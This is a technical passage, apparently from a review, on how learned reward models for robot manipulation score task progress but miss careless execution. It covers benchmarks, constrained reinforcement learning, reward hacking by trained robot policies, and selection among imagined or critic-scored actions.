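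The test can even rank a model that detects a fault below one that misses it. Suppose the lid knocks the bowl in the third of six frames. A model that misses the knock might score the frames 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, for a correlation of 1. A model that detects the knock might drop to 0 at that frame and then climb again, giving 0, 20, 0, 20, 40 and 60, for a correlation of 0.87.

Liang and colleagues tried a program that ignores the video and returns the elapsed time. Its correlation of 1.000 was higher than that of any reward model they tested.

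### What the training labels reward

Developers often train reward models on much the same quantity. ReWiND, a model from 2025, learns from successful videos and from artificial failures, which its developers make by playing part of a successful video backwards. With $r_t^-$ for the scores on an artificial failure, training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\left(r_t - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \left(r_t^-\right)^2\right]$$

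The target for a successful video is therefore the fraction of time that has passed. As in the training of Video-Language Critic, the target keeps rising even if the demonstrator bumps the bowl. The artificial failures don't correct this, because playing a video of a careful robot in reverse doesn't make the robot look careless.

*Robometer* uses the same target, $t/T$, for expert demonstrations and marks only the last frame as a success. It also trains the model to pick the better of two videos. In some pairs, one video shows the wrong task or runs partly backwards. In others, both robots attempt the same task, and the better video is the one in which the robot got further. *Robometer* describes these last pairs as teaching the model about execution quality, but two completed demonstrations never form such a pair, even if one robot worked carelessly.

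In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to grade a whole video from 1 to 5. Every grade describes the final state, and a 5 requires only that "the final state satisfies all the requirements". They gave a 5 to every demonstration they took from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. To create examples with lower grades, they paired successful videos with instructions that the robot hadn't fulfilled, or cut the videos short. Robot A and Robot B would both get a 5, since the lid is on the table and the bowl is upright.

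These labels make sense for teaching a model to judge whether a robot has finished a task. Any sensitivity to manner must come from elsewhere, such as the underlying vision-language model's general knowledge.

### Comparing the scores with human rankings

Tian and colleagues tested how sensitive reward models are to differences between attempts at the same task. They used recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites test robot policies without knowing which policy they are watching. The evaluator chooses an instruction, several policies attempt it from similar starting positions, and the evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100. The test covered 723 tasks with two to six attempts each. For every pair of attempts that the evaluator had scored differently, the researchers checked whether a reward model ranked them in the same order.

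The researchers compared three reward models. They trained the first, ReWiND, on Open X-Embodiment. The second, GVL, prompts a vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to score each frame. The third, Robo-Dopamine, is a vision-language model that its developers trained further to estimate progress. It compares the robot's video with a goal image, which the researchers took from the end of another successful attempt.

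| Type of task | Number of tasks | Pairs in the same order as the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 427 | 72% to 77% |
| Reorienting objects, pouring | 98 | low to mid 60s |
| Using tools | 47 | 52% to 62% |

Chance accuracy is 50%. The result for tool use is uncertain because there were few tasks. If those tasks yielded 150 pairs, for example, the standard error would be at least 4 percentage points, so the weakest model may be no better than chance.

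RoboArena's evaluators gave 0 for failure, 100 for success and a score in between for partial success. The rankings therefore mostly reflect how much of the task each robot completed, so the decline doesn't show specifically that the models judge manner poorly. A model could do badly on tool use because it can't tell how much of a whiteboard the robot has wiped.

Two videos provide more direct evidence. In the video with the lid, all three models raised their scores during the collision, despite the explicit instruction to avoid it. In the other, a robot poured nuts from a cup onto a plate and spilled some beside it. GVL and ReWiND kept raising their scores during the spill. The spilled nuts stayed in view, so detecting the spill afterwards didn't require memory.

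GVL's prompt partly explains its failure with the bowl. It told GPT-5 to consider unsafe behaviour and allowed a score of 0 for a clear violation. But it presented the frames in random order and told GPT-5 to evaluate each one independently, so frames from after the bowl has settled cannot lose points for the knock.

The researchers ranked the attempts by summing each model's scores over all frames, so a robot that takes the direct route can again make up for a knock by arriving earlier. Some of the models' disagreement with people may therefore come from the summing, since a model that recognised the knock perfectly could still rank Robot B first.

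### Showing the model examples of failure

Tian and colleagues then gave GVL three kinds of information about failures. They chose GVL because they could add examples to its prompt without retraining.

A language model condensed the evaluators' comments on each task into short descriptions of common failures, such as approaching the goal but touching a forbidden region. These descriptions hardly improved the rankings. GPT-5 could presumably interpret the words, but it didn't reliably connect them with the robot's actions in the images.

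Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, such as picking, placing and pushing. Failures in these tasks tend to be obvious, for example when the robot grabs the wrong object. The videos did not help with tool use, where a robot may make progress but touch things unsafely or put an object down where it could fall.

For the harder tasks, GVL also needed examples showing when a failure should lower the score and by how much. Nobody had scored the videos frame by frame, so the researchers had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times, with some randomness. They kept a set of scores that ranked the two attempts as the human evaluator had, and used the worse attempt's scores as an example. This raised accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. When a robot dropped a whiteboard wiper in one video, GVL's score fell sharply only if it had been given such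 examples.

The examples may be crude. Even a model that ordered the pair at random would have a $1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 99.9\%$ chance of getting the order right at least once in ten tries. The scores that the researchers kept could therefore have dropped at the wrong moment or for the wrong reason. They still helped, which suggests that better frame-by-frame labels could help more.

The gains are also specific to tasks that somebody had already watched robots fail at, because the descriptions came from comments on the same tasks the model was judging. If the 10% means ten percentage points, it would bring tool use to at most 72%, about where the models started on pick-and-place.

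### The case for collecting bad data

Tian and colleagues conclude that robotics needs far more recordings of bad behaviour. Developers of language models can produce bad answers easily, and people can judge them by reading. A robot's proposed actions are numbers, so people have to see the robot carry them out to judge them, which takes time and can break things. Most robot datasets also leave out failures because they are mainly meant to give policies examples to imitate.

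They therefore ask companies and laboratories to stop discarding the failures that happen anyway during testing and normal operation. They also call for simulators and world models that can generate realistic failures, more projects like RoboArena, and tests that use real robot videos scored frame by frame by people.

One objection is that vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents on the internet. Tian and colleagues answer that those examples don't show which robot behaviours people would penalise, or by how much. Their own experiment supports this, because describing the failures to GPT-5 made little difference, whereas scored examples did. (They also consider the objection that the models lack the necessary senses, which is right about hidden forces but not about a visible knock.)

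Another proposal is to skip collecting failures and have reward models estimate their own uncertainty. But measuring how often a model approves bad executions still requires some bad executions to test it on. As with safety filters, uncertainty estimates would also miss familiar kinds of carelessness, because the model would not be uncertain about them.

A third alternative is to replace learned scores with explicit rules, for example in temporal logic. Tian and colleagues say such rules are easier to check and need less data, but have been hard to scale to varied real-world conditions. They see the two approaches as complementary and cite Embedding Temporal Logic as a possible way to connect them. A rule seems the better choice for a definite requirement such as "don't touch the bowl", while bad examples are more useful for faults that are hard to define, such as an unstable placement.

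Lee and colleagues tested how well a reward model learns from real failures alone. They trained their smaller model with and without the artificial negatives, keeping RoboArena's real failures in both versions. The numbers are average errors on the five-point scale, so lower is better.

| Training data | All test videos | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures and artificial negatives | 0.85 | 0.81 |
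| Real failures only | 1.45 | 0.80 |

Lee and colleagues reasonably infer that RoboArena's failures, which come from a single type of robot, are not enough for a general reward model. But most of the other test videos got their low grades through the same relabelling and cutting as the artificial negatives, so a model trained on those negatives has an advantage on them. Training on the artificial negatives made no difference on RoboArena's natural failures. So the experiment is compatible with Tian and colleagues' position, provided that the real failures come from many robots and settings.

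### Scores that follow the execution instead of the task

Liang and colleagues published a more recent test, RRM-Bench-1K, in November 2026. It contains 1,117 videos of five types of real robot attempting 52 tasks. People marked when the robot met each requirement of a task and when it lost something it had already achieved. A program used these marks to compute the true state of the task at every moment. The researchers tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general models and one model that chooses between fixed answers.

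Four groups of videos separate the state of the task from things that usually go along with it:

- In the first group, the robot makes the right movement without the effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- In the second, the robot handles objects competently but breaks a constraint. It may use the wrong object or destination, leave something out, or skip a step that had to come first.
- In the third, the robot achieves something and then loses it, for example by knocking over a shelf it has just filled.
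- In the fourth, the camera doesn't show what matters.

The second group was the hardest and is the closest to manner, though it includes nothing about gentleness or accidental contact. The main test was whether a model's score moved in the right direction from one second to the next. The true state rose in 90% of the transitions that counted, so a program that always predicts a rise does fairly well, and the challenge is to detect the falls. On the videos with broken constraints, 19 of 26 evaluators did worse than this program on a measure that weights rises and falls equally.

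The table compares the usual test with the F1 score for detecting falls. The general models received all frames of a video in order.

| Evaluator | Usual test (VOC) | Falls, all videos | Falls, broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| RoboReward (4B) | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
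| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B) | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

VLAC-Cut, whose training included annotated failures and recoveries, had a mediocre result on the usual test but was the best at detecting falls on the broken constraints. Its score there was still low, at 0.23.

Liang and colleagues also compared different causes of a fall. The general models predicted a fall clearly more often than usual after a robot dropped an object, but hardly more often than usual after an object landed in the wrong place. In one video, a robot put a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full completion. Some specialised models reacted to wrong placements more often, but none caught more than half of them.

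The researchers' explanation is that a drop looks like a setback, whereas a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. Many careless executions probably look like progress too, such as when a lid brushes the bowl but continues smoothly to the table.

In 131 executions, the robot lost progress along the way or never finished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the moment-by-moment scores correlated more with elapsed time than with the true state of the task in most of these executions. This happened in 75% of them for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The typical difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05, so the scores tended to follow elapsed time but were not completely insensitive to the task. Larger models in the same series did hardly better than smaller ones.

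The models were much better at judging whole executions. For each of 28 tasks, Liang and colleagues picked the attempt with the highest final score. GPT-6.1 Sol's top-scoring attempt was the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. It gave only 6% of failed attempts from the first two groups a final score typical of a success, though VLAC-Cut did so half the time. The best models are therefore more reliable for choosing between finished attempts than for identifying when something went wrong.

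None of the models could indicate that the view was insufficient. Even if the camera showed nothing of the task, most of the general models still predicted progress when asked to compare two neighbouring frames. This is partly because the prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as answers. But a robot's arm often hides the contact that matters, and a score with no option to abstain doesn't show when this has happened.

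RRM-Bench-1K would not reward a model for judging manner either. If the robot knocks a bowl that isn't part of the task, the true state, as defined by the benchmark, keeps rising, so a model that lowered its score at that moment would get the transition wrong.

### Quality among successful executions

To measure manner separately, a test has to compare executions that all succeed. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Success*, did this for eight simulated tasks from LIBERO, a widely used collection. Their version, LIBERO-Elegant, adds an "implicit task constraint" to each task, a rule that people would expect the robot to follow although the instruction doesn't mention it. There are four kinds, with two tasks each:

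| Kind of constraint | Example | Could a final image show a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Hold the ketchup until it rests in the basket | No |
| Position | Centre the bowl on the plate | Yes |
| Alignment | Put the book into its holder straight | Yes |
| No collisions | Push the plate without touching other objects | Only if something ends up displaced |

The simulator checks these rules automatically. For the ketchup, it checks that the gripper is still holding the bottle when the bottle reaches the bottom of the basket, so dropping it in from above doesn't count. For collisions, it checks whether nearby objects have kept their positions. A robot might therefore pass after bumping an object that wobbles and settles back in place, even though the rule is supposed to prevent contact.

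All 327 human demonstrations in the set complete their task, but Mao and colleagues rated only 148 (45%) as high quality. Training labels can miss this difference in quality. ReWiND's target would rise to 1 for all 327 demonstrations, and RoboReward's labels would give each a 5.

Mao and colleagues also trained four robot policies on these tasks. On average, 40% to 50% of attempts succeeded and met the constraint. The other attempts either failed the task or completed it but broke the constraint, and these figures don't separate the two.

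The simulator's checks need a separate rule for every task. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the rules from demonstrations. Its method, SPECTRA, starts from 30 scripted demonstrations in simulation and records the relative positions of the objects, the gripper and the table. It divides each phase of the task into ten steps so it can compare the same stage of fast and slow executions.

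The main idea is that demonstrations vary freely where precision doesn't matter and agree closely where it does. A peg may approach a hole from many directions, but just before insertion it's always aligned with the hole. SPECTRA treats a direction of movement or rotation as constrained if the demonstrations vary by less than 4 mm along it. For a new execution, it divides each deviation along a constrained direction $i$ by the spread among the demonstrations. This gives $z_i$, and only the part beyond a tolerance $z_0$ counts. In slightly simplified form, the cost of a frame with $n$ constrained directions and the quality of the whole execution are

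$$c_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(|z_i| - z_0,\, 0\big), \qquad Q = \gamma\, e^{-\bar c/2}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cost over the frames, and $\gamma$ is 1 if the objects end up in the right place and 0 otherwise.

Genua and colleagues compared $Q$ with the judgment of 15 people, who rated 105 executions of seven simulated tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives rank correlations with the average human rating.

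| Measure | All 105 executions | 81 successful executions |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Score based on learned progress | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B watching the video | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Shorter path of the gripper | – | 0.42 |
| Smoother movement (less jerk) | – | 0.33 |

Qwen3-VL received the same quality criteria as the human raters, but its ratings of successful executions were almost unrelated to theirs. It's a mid-sized open model from 2025, and the strongest current models might do better. Individual raters also agreed less about quality when all the executions were successful, although the average of 15 ratings was still reliable.

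Comparing people's ratings with simple measures of movement shows that good manner depends on the task. When the robots closed a drawer, people preferred smooth movements, and smoothness predicted their ratings better than SPECTRA did (0.54 against 0.22). When the robots inserted a peg, smoother and shorter movements got worse ratings because people cared about alignment. SPECTRA detected a gripper dragging a bin along while releasing a ball into it, even though the dragging didn't slow the task or make the movement less smooth.

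SPECTRA handles only rigid objects and needs their exact positions, which on a real robot requires a separate tracking program. It doesn't measure force. It also counts any strategy missing from the demonstrations as a deviation, even if the strategy is good.

SPECTRA would also barely penalize a brief knock, because it averages over frames. Suppose the lid tips the bowl for half a second of a ten-second execution, moving the bowl's surface by about 30 mm. The bowl never tips in the demonstrations, so SPECTRA would use its minimum spread of 3 mm, which gives $z = 10$. With a tolerance of 2 and ten constrained directions, the penalty for each of these frames is 0.8. The average over the execution is then 0.04, and $Q$ is 0.98, only slightly below the 0.99 that careful executions typically get. If the lid merely pushed the bowl sideways, there might be no penalty, because the demonstrations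 start with the objects in different places and SPECTRA would treat the bowl's position on the table as free to vary.

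## What happens when a robot is trained or steered by a manner score

A score that detects knocks against the bowl affects the robot's behaviour only once a designer decides how to use it. During training, the designer can penalise each knock or limit how many are allowed. The designer can also leave the policy unchanged and use the score to choose among the actions the policy proposes, either at every step or only when something seems to be going wrong. These choices can lead to different behaviour, and the score's mistakes do more harm in some uses than in others.

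### A price or a limit

Suppose a robot can carry the lid in two ways. The fast plan earns 10 points for the task and has a 0.3 chance of a collision. The slow plan earns 8 points and has a 0.01 chance. With a penalty of 5 points per collision, the expected totals are

$$10 - 5 \cdot 0.3 = 8.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 8 - 5 \cdot 0.01 = 7.95$$

so the robot takes the fast plan and hits the bowl in nearly a third of its attempts. If the designer instead allows at most 0.05 collisions per attempt, only the slow plan qualifies.

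A penalty above $2/0.29 \approx 6.9$ would also have led to the slow plan. But if the fast plan earned 13 points, the penalty would have to exceed 17.2, whereas the limit of 0.05 would work in both cases. To choose the right penalty, the designer has to know what the robot could gain by being careless.

Researchers call the version with a limit a constrained Markov decision process. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected task reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost, here the number of collisions. With a budget $d$, the problem is

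$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a formulation that scores violations of each requirement separately and sets a limit for each score, so a robot can't make up for hitting the bowl by gripping the lid gently.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit back into a penalty and let training adjust its size. The Lagrangian form is

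$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_{\pi} \; \Big[ J_R(\pi) - \lambda \big( J_C(\pi) - d \big) \Big]$$

After each round of training, the multiplier $\lambda$ changes in proportion to how far the measured cost $\hat J_C$ is from the budget:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

In the example, suppose $\lambda$ starts at 5 and $\alpha = 1$. The fast plan exceeds the budget by 0.25 collisions per attempt, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.25 per round and reaches 7 after eight rounds. The robot then switches to the slow plan, which is 0.04 below the budget, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.04 per round, and three rounds later the robot switches back to the fast plan. In the long run, the robot uses the fast plan about 14% of the time and averages exactly 0.05 collisions per attempt.

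If the robot may alternate between the two plans, this mixture is the best solution because it averages 8.28 points instead of 8. An expected budget limits only the average, so careful attempts can offset reckless ones. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that such a budget therefore doesn't guarantee safety in any single execution. *ShieldVLA* (2026) adds that the multiplier tends to oscillate and that the method is sensitive to its settings. A budget of zero would express "never touch the bowl", but neither plan in the example meets it, so $\lambda$ would rise forever.

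*Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) argues against turning non-negotiable requirements into trade-offs, but accepts penalties for soft preferences that have no clear threshold. A penalty is therefore usually suitable for smooth movement but not for contact with the bowl.

### When a learned score measures the cost

Training can enforce a limit only as accurately as the score measures the behavior being limited. If a detector registers only one collision in ten, the fast plan appears to have a collision rate of 0.03, which is within the limit, and training selects it. False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the detector finds every collision but also flags 5% of clean attempts, the slow plan's rate appears to be 0.06, and neither plan appears to meet the limit.

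*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot policy with a learned collision cost. It trains the policy inside a video world model, so the robot doesn't have to hit anything while it learns. A small network predicts the probability of contact at each step, and the cost of an execution is the average of its 16 highest probabilities. A brief contact therefore still raises the cost noticeably, even among hundreds of harmless steps.

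SafeDojo raised the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision from 39% to 53% in simulated tasks with obstacles near the target object. SafeVLA, an earlier method that also uses a multiplier, reached 45%. But about one in six of SafeDojo's successful attempts still included a collision. In a test on one task, the network predicted a cost of 0.10, half the budget of 0.2, but this shows only that the policy met the limit by the network's own estimate. The designers also still had to tune the multiplier's starting value. On that task, 58% of attempts succeeded safely when it started at 0.2, but only 26% at 0.6.

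General image scores are a weaker basis for a limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, added CLIP scores to the training of simulated cars. Similarity to descriptions of good driving earned a bonus, and similarity to sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" was used in the multiplier update. The share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the densest traffic but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the lightest.

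The warning sentences contributed almost nothing. The update averaged their scores over a whole round of training, which would erase the timing of even a perfect warning. In a separate racing task, none of the CLIP scores rose before a collision.

A low cost can also mean that the robot did very little. In the dense traffic, 28.6% of episodes with the CLIP scores had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without them. A robot that never lifts the lid satisfies every limit on collisions, so fewer collisions can't be read as an improvement without the success rate.

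### Why training finds the score's mistakes

A reward model that ranks finished videos well may still be too inaccurate to train on. Suppose one execution in a thousand is careless in a way that the model mistakenly gives full marks. Someone comparing ten videos has a 1% chance of seeing such an execution, but a training run of 5,000 attempts has a 99% chance of including one, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Liang and colleagues conclude that the harder a policy optimises against a reward model, the more accurate the model has to be. To choose among finished executions, the model only has to rank them correctly.

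*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers trained a policy with different rewards, for 5,040 attempts each, and used the simulator to check which drawer it opened. They then ran the trained policies on a real arm. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot opened the upper drawer further and didn't open the middle one.

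| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| True result from the simulator | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

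Success and wrong-drawer failures rose together with either reward model, so a designer who watched only the success rate would have thought training was going well. Testing Robometer beforehand would also have been reassuring, because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure 54% of the time, barely better than chance, but wrong-drawer failures made up only about a sixth of all failures.

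The explanation lies in what the other failures scored. If a penalty keeps the trained policy close to the initial policy $\pi_0$, the best policy multiplies the probability of each execution $\tau$ by a factor that depends on its score $r(\tau)$:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Successes had an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all other failures about 0.18. With $\beta = 0.5$, and giving every execution its group's average score, the factors are 3.6 for successes, 3.4 for wrong-drawer failures and 1.4 for other failures. Successes would then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, close to the measured results. Both shares grow as the share of failures that made no real progress shrinks, even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures.

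Under weak optimisation, a kind of failure becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the executions it competes with. Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube and ignore a similar one. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so correct and wrong stacks competed directly. They predicted that wrong stacks would become more common in one of three arrangements. Training with Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

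The rule also gives the designer a check that needs only a few hundred runs of the initial policy. A person or simulator labels the outcomes, and the designer compares the average scores. The rule's prediction was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them it was made in advance. Optimising more gently slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures but did not stop it. In some experiments with stronger optimisation, these failures displaced successes, lowering the success rate.

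*CriticHack* tested wrong objects, not rough handling, but the same arithmetic should apply to a robot that hits the bowl. Suppose that at first 10% of attempts are careful successes, 10% are careless successes and 80% fail. If both kinds of success score 0.9 and failures score 0.2, with $\beta = 0.3$ each kind of success rises to 36% of attempts, and the robot hits the bowl more than three times as often. Lowering the score of careless successes to 0.8 would not stop this initial increase, because 0.8 is still far above the average. The deduction would begin to matter once most attempts succeeded.

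The repair in the last row of the table is harder to apply to manner. After each attempt, the researchers put every object that the instruction hadn't named back in its original place in the simulator, rendered the images again and gave those to Robometer, so the robot could gain nothing by opening the wrong drawer. But this would also stand a toppled vase upright, and the new images wouldn't show that it had fallen. A simpler rule that gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved failed in the drawer task, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

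### Choosing by an imagined outcome

Instead of training on the score, a robot can sample several action sequences from its policy and carry out the one with the best score. Tian and colleagues write this choice among $K$ candidates as

$$\mathbf{a}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}^1, \dots, \mathbf{a}^K} \; \mathbb{E}\big[ R(o_{t:t+H};\, c) \big]$$

where $c$ is the instruction and $o_{t:t+H}$ are the images that would follow the candidate. The score can't push the robot beyond what its policy already proposes, so this puts less pressure on the score's mistakes than training does. However, nobody has a video of an action that the robot hasn't taken yet, so a world model has to predict one, and its prediction can be wrong too.

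Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, measured how often such predictions mislead. They generated 32,000 predicted videos and paired each one with an execution of the same actions in a simulator. From the simulator's records they computed five scores between 0 and 1:

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Task progress ($P$) | Approach to the target and useful changes to objects |
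| Goal correctness ($G$) | Whether the robot handles the right object and moves it to the right place |
| Manipulation quality ($M$) | How well the robot grasps, carries and places |
| Safety ($S$) | Abnormal contact, excessive actions and abrupt changes |
| Execution stability ($E$) | Smoothness, reversals of direction and needless gripper switching |

They combined these into one measure of quality:

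$$v = (0.35P + 0.30G + 0.20M + 0.15E)\,(0.35 + 0.65S)$$

If safety is low, the overall score is capped at 0.339, however well the robot does otherwise. This is stricter than an ordinary penalty but weaker than a constraint. An unsafe but otherwise perfect sequence gets 0.339, while standing still safely gets about 0.15, so a robot that picks the higher score would choose the unsafe sequence if these were its only options.

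A reward model then learned to predict this quality from the imagined videos. The test used 384 situations with five candidate action sequences each, including one existing sequence from a demonstration or an earlier policy. The model rated a different candidate highest in 310 situations. In 219 of these (71%), that candidate was worse than the existing sequence when executed. Average quality still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, so the improvements must have been larger on average than the losses.

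Both the world model and the reward model contributed to the errors. The reward model picked the best of the five candidates 33% of the time from imagined videos. A version given recordings of the executions did so 51% of the time, and a version given only the starting image and the planned actions did so 30% of the time, so the imagined videos added little. The sequences lasted at most 0.4 seconds, and predictions over a whole task would probably be less reliable.

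Kong and colleagues responded by training a second network, the auditor, to predict when the reward model was likely to overestimate a candidate. A candidate then replaced the existing sequence only if its predicted advantage was large enough and the risk predicted by the auditor was acceptably low. This reduced the number of replacements to 111, of which 59 (53%) were still worse than the sequences they replaced.

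The researchers trained a policy to imitate the selected executions. Its success rate was 73.3% with the existing sequences, 74.2% when the reward model chose alone and 76.3% with the auditor. These rates measure only whether the robot finished the task. A test on a real arm also measured manner, though it used recorded videos instead of imagined ones. In 60 groups of five recordings, the share of selected executions that were complete and had no collisions or other faults rose from 58% to 70% with the auditor. In one group, the auditor rejected a push that hit an obstacle, which the reward model had favoured.

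### Stepping in at critical moments

Scoring several candidates at every step takes a lot of computation, so Mao and colleagues do it only at moments that seem critical, a method they call just-in-time intervention. The policy learns from all the LIBERO-Elegant demonstrations, including those that complete the task but break its unstated rule, so it picks up both good and bad behavior.

A separate network, the critic, learns to tell these habits apart. The researchers marked a window of 25 frames around the moment when the rule mattered most, with a reward of 1 if the demonstrator followed the rule there and 0 otherwise. The critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates how much of this reward will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It learns to satisfy

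$$Q(s_t, a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

so an early movement gets credit for making a careful release possible later. An additional training term discourages high estimates for actions that are absent from the demonstrations, since nothing in the data could correct them.

While the robot works, the critic evaluates each action the policy proposes. Let $q_t$ be the critic's latest estimate and $\bar q_t$ the average over a short window. If $|q_t - \bar q_t|$ exceeds a threshold, the program samples several alternatives from the policy and executes the one with the highest estimate. For example, estimates of 0.60, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.40 have an average of 0.56. The latest differs from that average by 0.16, so a threshold of 0.10 would trigger an intervention. A sudden rise also triggers one, because it may mean that the robot has reached a critical moment in the task.

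The share of attempts that completed the task and followed the rule rose from 49.8% to 67.2% with one policy and from 46.0% to 67.2% with another. On a real arm with six tasks, it rose from 34.3% to 58.0%. With a critic trained only on whether the attempt succeeded, the first policy reached 56.8%, so the labels for manner account for about ten of the 17 points it gained. On similar tasks with unfamiliar objects, the share also rose, from 53.0% to 68.6%.

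Intervening only at critical moments required over 60% fewer interventions than choosing among candidate actions at every step, and gave better results. The results may be better because each choice gives the robot another chance to pick an action that the critic overrates.

The method has two safety gaps. It intervenes only when the critic's estimate changes, so it never corrects a robot that is careless from the start and has a steady estimate of 0.2. It also chooses only among the policy's own proposals, whereas AnySafe can override them with a fallback policy. If each proposal has a 10% chance of avoiding the bowl and the program samples eight independent ones, there is a 43% chance that all eight would hit it. The program would still execute the one with the highest estimate, because it has no option to stop.
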